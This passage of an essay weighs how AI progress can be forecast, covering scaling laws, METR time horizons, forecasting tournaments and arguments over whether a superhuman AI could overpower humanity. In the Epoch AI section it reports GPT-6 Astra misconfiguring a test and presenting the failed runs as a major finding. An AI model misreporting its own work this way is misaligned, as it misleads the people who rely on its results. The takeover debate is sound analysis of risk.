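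Even a correct prediction of the error reveals little about what a network can do. An error of 1.94 means that the network typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. The formula predicts that 100 times the computation would raise this to about 16%. Those two numbers don't show whether the larger network could find out why an experiment failed.

### From error to abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small networks did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3's smaller versions, for example, could hardly do arithmetic, and scores rose sharply only at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of training computation. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller networks' results.

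Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and the marker gives credit only if every digit is right. A network that gets each digit right half the time will get 3% of the sums right. At 80% per digit it will get 33%, and at 95% it will get 77%. The score can therefore jump even if the network's accuracy per digit improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

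This removes some of the mystery but only part of the forecasting problem. Someone who needs the sum still sees a tool go from useless to useful over a narrow range of network sizes. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster has to know which smaller skill is improving steadily and how errors in it combine. For addition, the smaller skill is getting a digit right, but nobody has a list of the skills involved in running a research project.

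In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed existing results to check how often task scores follow a predictable curve. Scores improved predictably with falling prediction error in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores jumped, stayed flat, got worse, rose and fell, or were too noisy to show a pattern. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the error, could turn one pattern into another.

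The networks were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave more regularly. Some tasks are also predictable. For example, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from networks trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. But a forecaster who doesn't know in advance whether a new task is among the predictable 39% can't rely on the curve for it.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

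Another approach is to leave out the prediction error and measure abilities directly, year after year. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, does this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Pay skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. Average the times of those who succeed.
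2. Have the AI system attempt each task six times.
3. Fit a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on LessWrong, reports that the model's success rate reached 80% only on tasks of 25 minutes or less. Those two figures make *k* about 0.815. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

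These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a freelancer or new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

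METR published its first results in March 2025, and Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) summarised them. The best of 13 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR calculated that if this continued, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Models improved so quickly that METR began to run out of long tasks. In January METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its February 2026 progress report described the larger set as nearly saturated. As a result, the horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, could have been anywhere between 5 and 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

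METR added harder and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

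Training methods may explain part of this difference, because reinforcement learning is easier to apply to code and mathematics, which a computer can score, than to research plans. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

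### One year ahead, by hand

If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double 3.33 times in the next year:

27 hours × 2<sup>12 ÷ 3.6</sup> = 27 × 10.1 ≈ 272 hours

The horizon would be about seven 40-hour weeks in November 2027. It would pass METR's one-month mark after nine and a half months, in about September 2027, at least a year earlier than METR's 2025 calculation implied.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from 59 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than the rate METR now estimates. (METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

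| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's current estimate) | 272 hours |
| 4.2 months (average since March 2025) | 196 hours |
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | 89 hours |

Whichever rate the forecaster picks, the calculation assumes that:

- Developers will keep finding improvements at the same pace for a year, and will keep paying for them.
- The starting figure of 27 hours is about right.
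- The work consists of self-contained tasks with answers that can be checked.
- A success rate of one in two is good enough. If the curve keeps the shape it had for GPT-5, the horizon for 80% success would be about 50 hours instead of 272.
- METR can still measure the result, which means finding tasks that take seven weeks and paying several people to finish each one.

An error in the starting figure has a fairly small effect on forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In the example above, that gives anything from 118 to 626 hours. But at 3.6 months per doubling, it would move the date on which models reach a given level by only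 about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

Trends like this one contain information that a possibility proof leaves out. The horizon rose between 2025 and 2026 because companies spent money, bought chips, tried ideas and used the ones that worked. The data already reflect the combined effect of these causes, so someone can extend the curve without listing them or knowing which weights training will produce.

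The disadvantage is that the calculation has only one input, the date. Unlike the rocket equation, which can show how a 10% slower exhaust affects the cargo, the formula for the horizon cannot show the effect of a 10% cut in spending, a shortage of chips or a pause for security. Estimating those effects requires a theory of what causes the trend.

Trends can also change slope. A forecaster in March 2025 who extrapolated the seven-month doubling time would have expected a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR measured. METR had noted in its first paper that growth was faster in 2024, and a forecaster who relied only on the recent data would have done better, but there is no general rule for how much past data to include.

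*How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, compares METR's curve with Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Chips kept improving exponentially for over 50 years, which makes Moore's law one of the most successful extrapolations. But in 1975 Moore changed the doubling time to two years. Over 50 years, doubling every year gives about 34 million times as many components as doubling every two years.

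AI may be speeding up its own progress. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If the cause is spending, progress will slow when investors stop increasing it, but if the cause is AI's help with research, forecasts that extend the past trend in a straight line are likely to be too low.

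### Time horizons inside the companies

Nathan Witkin thinks METR's measurements are almost useless for judging whether AI will replace workers. In *Against the METR graph*, he objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. He also lists ways the tasks differ from real work, most of which METR had already acknowledged. A computer scores every task, no task requires coordinating with other people, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom do lasting damage.

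OpenAI estimates from records of its own research that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Its agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of only two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours that METR found for public models. So Witkin is right that a forecaster can't read METR's figure as the length of an ordinary job that AI can do.

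The OpenAI figures fit METR's trend better than they fit its level. The agents succeeded on 35% of the longer tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. At METR's current rate it would have nearly quadrupled, which the OpenAI figures neither confirm nor rule out.

Naam is more pessimistic because he looks at the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts this at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. The 80% figure matters more than the 50% one to an employer who wants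 to hand over work without checking it. But the 80% figure is sensitive to the size of the adjustment, since a few impossible requests can keep even an excellent worker below 80%.

All of these figures also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement might come from changes in this choice. Such changes could exaggerate the progress if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, or hide some of it if they have started delegating harder ones.

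Performance also varies between parts of the job, which a single figure doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Another part of the job is deciding what to try next. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

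### How forecasters did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity and answered shorter-term questions about technology. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics. In 2025 the institute scored the answers it could check by then. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

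| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics competition for school students. The superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold.

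The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four results would happen, if the results were independent. They were not, because faster progress in general would raise all four scores, so it is fairer to count this as one large mistake about the speed of AI than as four separate ones. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The tournament doesn't show that experts are generally better forecasters, since the institute found the two groups about equally accurate over all the questions it could score.

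Other forecasters expected too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was based on a time horizon that grows faster than exponentially. Its curve had the task length for 80% success reaching four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would do eight times as well that year. None did, but Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months after the forecast date. When growth is exponential, a forecast that is ten times too high can be only a year too early.

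People who follow AI closely have also underestimated it recently. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A naive extrapolation, thezvi adds, puts AI systems that improve themselves without human help less than a year away. Naam looks at much the same evidence but expects far slower progress because he gives more weight to the companies' records of everyday work.

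Surveys of larger groups give later dates, and those dates change from one survey to the next. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The corresponding date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the wording of the question.

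The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys a panel of more than 300 experts. In the first results, from 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The panel gave those answers about a year before METR measured a horizon of 27 hours. By surveying the same people again, the institute can see whether they change their minds in proportion to the evidence.

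### A test solved in eight months and a test nobody passes

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive puzzles, similar to video games, that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach the goal efficiently. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the best AI models scored under 1%. Those scores alone would have given a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from.

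By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and thezvi quotes them in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, at a cost of $24,200, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, at a cost of $4,100. MindStudio, an AI company, explains that the adapted setup lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as it normally would in OpenAI's products.

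The same weights produced scores 30 points apart on the two setups. A test score is only a lower bound on what people can get out of a model. The 100% is the relevant figure for what this model can do, but the 70.3% is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models, which were also tested on the standard setup. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the earlier result a real leap in how well models explore unfamiliar environments and how efficiently they learn to do so, but the foundation has warned that a perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

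Epoch AI gets very different results when it gives AI models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, some newer and some older, met the standard for employees on any task.

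Many of the mistakes were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style when asked for a graphic, but it put in so much that the graphic was hard to read. In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

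Benchmark scores did not predict which model would do better on Epoch AI's own tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

Models can improve quickly while still passing no tasks, for the same reason that Schaeffer and colleagues gave for sudden jumps in arithmetic. Suppose a piece of work must meet 20 requirements to pass, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 82%, about 2% of attempts would pass. At 95%, about 36% would pass, and at 99%, about 82% would. Real requirements are not equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easy ones first, so the last few percentage points may take much longer than the calculation implies.

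Epoch AI also removes tasks from its test when models become good enough at them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, the best models could keep failing every task in the test while taking over more of the job.

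## The objection that AI risk arguments treat limits as expected outcomes

Some critics of AI risk arguments accept that machines could far surpass people but object to treating the limits of what is possible as a forecast. For example, a writer might point out that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, or that an ideal reasoner would need very little data to work out the laws of physics, and a few paragraphs later describe a machine with abilities like these defeating humanity. The critics say the writer also needs to explain why the systems that companies train would come near those limits.

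Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible. Pinker's examples included domed cities and jet-pack commuting. A possibility proof answers part of this objection by giving evidence that an outcome is possible, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely. Jet packs, for example, are possible, but almost nobody commutes with one.

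People often leave the linking step unstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left out at least one premise. Speakers stated 95% of their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. Both optimists and pessimists did this, though pessimists gave slightly more premises per conclusion. On whether AI might wipe out humanity, Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides disagree mostly about forecasts and causes, which linking premises supply, and rarely about present facts.

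### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this objection in detail against writers on the ethics of nanotechnology. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes sentences that begin with a technology that might exist one day and end by treating it as inevitable, with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, it is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doubts such a treatment will arrive in time is complicit in murder.

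Nordmann thought that exponential graphs encouraged this mistake. He quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell words by concentrating. The devices had improved from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and at a similar rate, according to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no trend led from steering a device to communicating thoughts. In 2023 a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through brain implants, less than half the speed of conversation. The projection was too fast, though not absurd. Nordmann could still reply that the implants decode attempted speech, not thoughts.

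Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made the two outcomes equally likely. The accusation is partly unfair, because an outcome can deserve consideration even if its probability is well below 50%.

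Someone who followed Nordmann's advice in 2007 would have set aside both molecular factories and human-level AI as incredible. They would have been right so far about the factories but would have missed a great deal of progress in AI. Arguments of the same form led to very different results, so readers cannot judge such arguments by form alone.

Nordmann did not object to all reasoning about the future. He contrasted these cases with global warming, where people first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. For AI, this means checking the premises that link limits to expected outcomes.

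### Four ways to link "possible" to "likely"

Bostrom proposed the most general link between possibility and prediction, which he called the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. If he is right, proving that such a capability is possible also shows that people will obtain it, provided that research continues.

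However, the prediction has no date, so someone could accept both the conjecture and Hanson's guess that molecular factories are centuries away. The conjecture also doesn't specify a method, so it does not show that training will produce the capability. People may also stop using a capability after developing it. Airlines carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, then stopped.

Competition is a reason to expect development to continue, and it is a stronger reason for AI than it was for molecular machines. Szabo worried that years of work on those machines would produce nothing to sell, whereas AI companies can sell each new model and use the money to train the next. But companies compete to make what buyers want, which may be well short of the most capable AI possible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that employers often prefer people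 who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Buyers may want the same from AI. Governments can also change what companies are allowed to compete on.

Another premise is that training is a very broad search. Training adjusts billions of weights in whatever way improves the score, whereas aircraft designers compare a limited number of designs. If some settings of the weights would produce a mind far better than ours, a search this broad might find them even if nobody could design such a mind. Training has produced many abilities that nobody planned, which gives this premise some support.

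However, a broad search can miss most of what exists. Training moves in small steps from a random start and tries only a tiny fraction of the possible settings. BERT's training did not find the weights that solve Zhang and colleagues' logic puzzles, although such weights existed. Training also needs a score that still distinguishes better from worse at very high levels of ability. Chess has one, because programs can play each other however good they become. Scoring two excellent research plans without carrying both out is much harder.

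Past trends can be used to estimate when a possible capability will arrive. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the underlying exponential had gone roughly as he expected over three years, give or take a year or two, although he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. Nordmann warned against treating such curves as laws of history. He argued that Moore's law held partly because the computer industry used it as a plan. AI companies also plan around their own trends, which may keep those trends going while funding lasts.

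But extrapolating a trend predicts only the quantity that people have measured. A forecaster can extend the trend in METR's time horizon to tasks that take people months, but nobody knows whether any particular horizon would be enough for an AI to overpower humanity. To forecast when an AI could do that, the forecaster also has to guess how capable it would need to be.

### One possibility proof and three forecasts

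Suppose three readers are certain that physical law permits AI far better than the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. Each estimates the probability that by the end of 2040 such an AI will exist and be able to overpower humanity. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the answers above it are "yes".

| Question | Confident reader | Undecided reader | Sceptical reader |
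|---|---|---|---|
| Will developers keep spending enough until 2040? | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| Can a training method they try produce such an AI at that cost? | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Will it do so by the end of 2040? | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Will the AI's advantage be enough to overpower people? | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| All four | 62% | 14% | 1% |

The readers' forecasts range from 1% to 62%, although they agree completely about the possibility proof. Better evidence about what is possible would hardly change these forecasts. If the undecided reader had been only 95% sure that physical law permits such an AI, their forecast would have been 13.7% instead of 14.4%. Raising their last answer from 50% to 80% would increase the forecast from 14.4% to 23%.

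A reader can easily count the same doubt twice in a calculation like this. Investors would probably stop paying if training stopped working, so if they are still paying in 2040, training has probably gone well. The second probability should therefore be higher than it would be if the reader knew nothing about spending.

The table also leaves out the possibility that some other method might produce such an AI if training cannot. If the undecided reader gives that a 20% chance, the second answer rises from 60% to 68%, and the total from 14% to 16%.

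*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) discusses critics who say that AI threatens humanity's existence only if a long series of conditions holds, so a single failed condition would prevent disaster. The paper replies that AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. This does not answer the critics, because harm today is not evidence that every condition for extinction will hold. A better reply would point to other routes to disaster, since a failed condition prevents disaster only if every route depends on it.

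### How much would extra intelligence achieve?

Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, mostly disputed runaway growth, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He still expected AI to surpass people in 30 or 40 years. One of his arguments is that speed alone is not intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. This is a fair objection to inferring ability from the speed of electronics, but it does not apply to Drexler's copied brain, which would start with a person's abilities.

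Walsh also argued that improvements may shrink. Suppose a system starts with an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and its first redesign adds 50 points. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the system will approach 200 but never pass it. But the limit depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If each redesign adds 90% as much as the one before, the limit is 600, and at 99% it is 5,100.

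Walsh argued in 2016 that better speech recognition had not led to better deep learning algorithms, and that people had made all the improvements to those algorithms. This argument is weaker now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. But his point about limits still holds. He saw no reason to think human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think the limit is far above it.

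Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, lists unlimited intelligence among the assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. Most of the concern does not depend on this assumption, because a limit of a hundred times human performance would not be reassuring.

Grace thinks the amount of headroom depends on the task. A machine cannot beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. She expects more headroom in tasks where people are held back by speed of thought or use inefficient methods, as in mental arithmetic, and in contests, where being slightly better than an opponent can be enough to win. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter, but does not think this is obvious.

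Grace also objects to drawing conclusions about humanity from a comparison between one AI and one person. People get most of their power from what others have discovered and shared. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them, and an AI slightly cleverer than him would not have cut that to an afternoon. This argument is much weaker when a company can run thousands of copies of an AI at once, and Grace allows that an entity on the scale of a society could achieve what a society can.

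In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can keep AI from gaining too much power. They also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not people working without it.

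"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are testable, and both rest on the claim that people already do close to as well at these tasks as the randomness in the outcomes allows. The paper does not count getting people to give £20 to charity as a proper test of the second prediction, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

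How much forecasters can improve depends on how much of the uncertainty is pure chance. Forecasts are often scored by the square of the difference between the probability given and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate seems to have a 60% chance of winning. If the uncertainty is pure chance, a forecaster who says 60% will score 0.24 on average and one who says 50% will score 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster can do only slightly better. But if the 60% reflects what people don't know, and better use of the available evidence would justify a forecast of 95%, the average score could fall to about 0.05. We can't tell which is true from people's scores alone.

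The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that their argument about jobs is separate from their argument about misuse. Companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects employment. Someone who wants to misuse it may not have to do any of this, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on stronger defences to reduce that danger.

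Some of the same limits appear in an optimistic essay by the head of an AI company. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks how much being smarter helps with a given task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and intelligence can also run short of the things it needs. He lists five constraints:

- Experiments, machines and other people respond at their own speed.
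- The necessary data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out some actions.
- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei therefore rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little, because intelligence can get around most of these constraints over time, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces slow animal experiments. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. One of his examples is CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, which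 suggests that insight was scarcer than data.

One reply in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* is to ask how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but this shows only that a way around them might exist. People need evidence like Amodei's about CRISPR to expect an AI to find one.

### Knowing the end but not the route

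Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that some features of the future are easy to predict even when others are very hard. They think it is hard to predict when and how superhuman AI will be developed, but easy to predict the outcome if people build it with anything like today's methods.

Predictions like this can be sound. Nobody can foresee the moves with which the best chess program would beat Magnus Carlsen, but the ratings of 3643 and 2882 make the result easy to predict. Under the standard formula, Carlsen's expected share of the points is

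1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(3643 − 2882) ÷ 400</sup>) ≈ 1.2%

(This comparison is rough, because computers and people get their ratings in separate competitions.) Similarly, we can predict that an ice cube in hot tea will melt without following each molecule. Almost every path the molecules could take leads to melted ice, and nothing outside the cup has to keep the process going.

Technologies often stop short of what is possible. No permanent Moon base was built by the end of the twentieth century, although someone could have predicted one after the 1969 landing because physics allowed it and engineers knew how to get there. Governments stopped paying, and after 1972 nobody landed on the Moon again for more than fifty years. An endpoint is easier to predict when many routes lead to it, when each step helps fund the next, and when developers have little reason to stop partway. Progress in AI does help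 fund further progress. It is less clear whether developers will have little reason to stop partway, because companies might do very well by selling systems that are useful but limited.

Drexler's claim that competition makes the endpoint predictable depends on the same conditions. Even when they hold, the endpoint might be three years away or three hundred, and governments would act very differently in the two cases.

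Yudkowsky and Soares do not make the mistake Nordmann described, at least about whether people will build superhuman AI. Their title begins with "if", and they call for an international halt, which would be pointless if they thought the technology was inevitable. Their claim about what would happen if people did build it needs separate support. The chess ratings are based on thousands of games, but there is no such record of contests between humanity and a much more capable machine.

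The definition of superintelligence can hide this gap. If the word means a machine that is better than humanity at every kind of strategy, the machine would win a conflict almost by definition. But the argument then needs a much stronger assumption, that training will produce such a machine, and critics can question it. If the word means only a machine that is better than the best experts at most tasks, the assumption is easier to satisfy, but victory no longer follows from the definition, and the limits that Grace and Amodei describe become relevant.

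### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Yudkowsky, contains one of the boldest claims about what a superior mind could infer. In a world where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common, the stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit a second. After about seven weeks the flickering stops, and people have a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Another grid arrives every ten years. By studying each one until the next arrives, they work out much of the physics of the universe that sent the message.

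Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using the data available to him efficiently. By the third frame of a falling apple, he writes, an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time. The reasoner might not consider the theory the most likely one, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

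Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner that considers every theory a computer could calculate and gives shorter ones more weight, as AIXI does. Each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. If a theory takes 10,000 bits to write down, its starting weight is 2<sup>−10,000</sup>, so it needs at least about 10,000 bits of evidence to become likely. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains over seven million bits, so the amount of data is no obstacle in principle.

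In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that most of those bits are useless for this purpose. A 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing with the lens cap on. After twenty frames of a falling apple, another frame adds very little. To learn that masses attract each other, the reasoner needs to see one mass pull on another, and a webcam cannot show this.

Titotal's example is two 100-gram apples half a metre apart. The gravitational force between them is about 2.7 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons, so in ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly ten times the width of an atom. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an error in calculating the acceleration, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity does. To measure the attraction between masses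 in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a heavy lead ball, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

The video could mislead the reasoner. Two falling apples move in the same direction and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. To explain this with Newton's theory, the reasoner would have to suppose an unseen object about 10<sup>25</sup> times as heavy as anything in the picture. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

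The reasoner also could not tell from the frames whether Newton or Einstein was right. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes that distance by roughly one part in a billion, or less than the width of an atom. The reasoner would therefore have to rank the two theories by simplicity, and titotal thinks Newton's would easily rank first.

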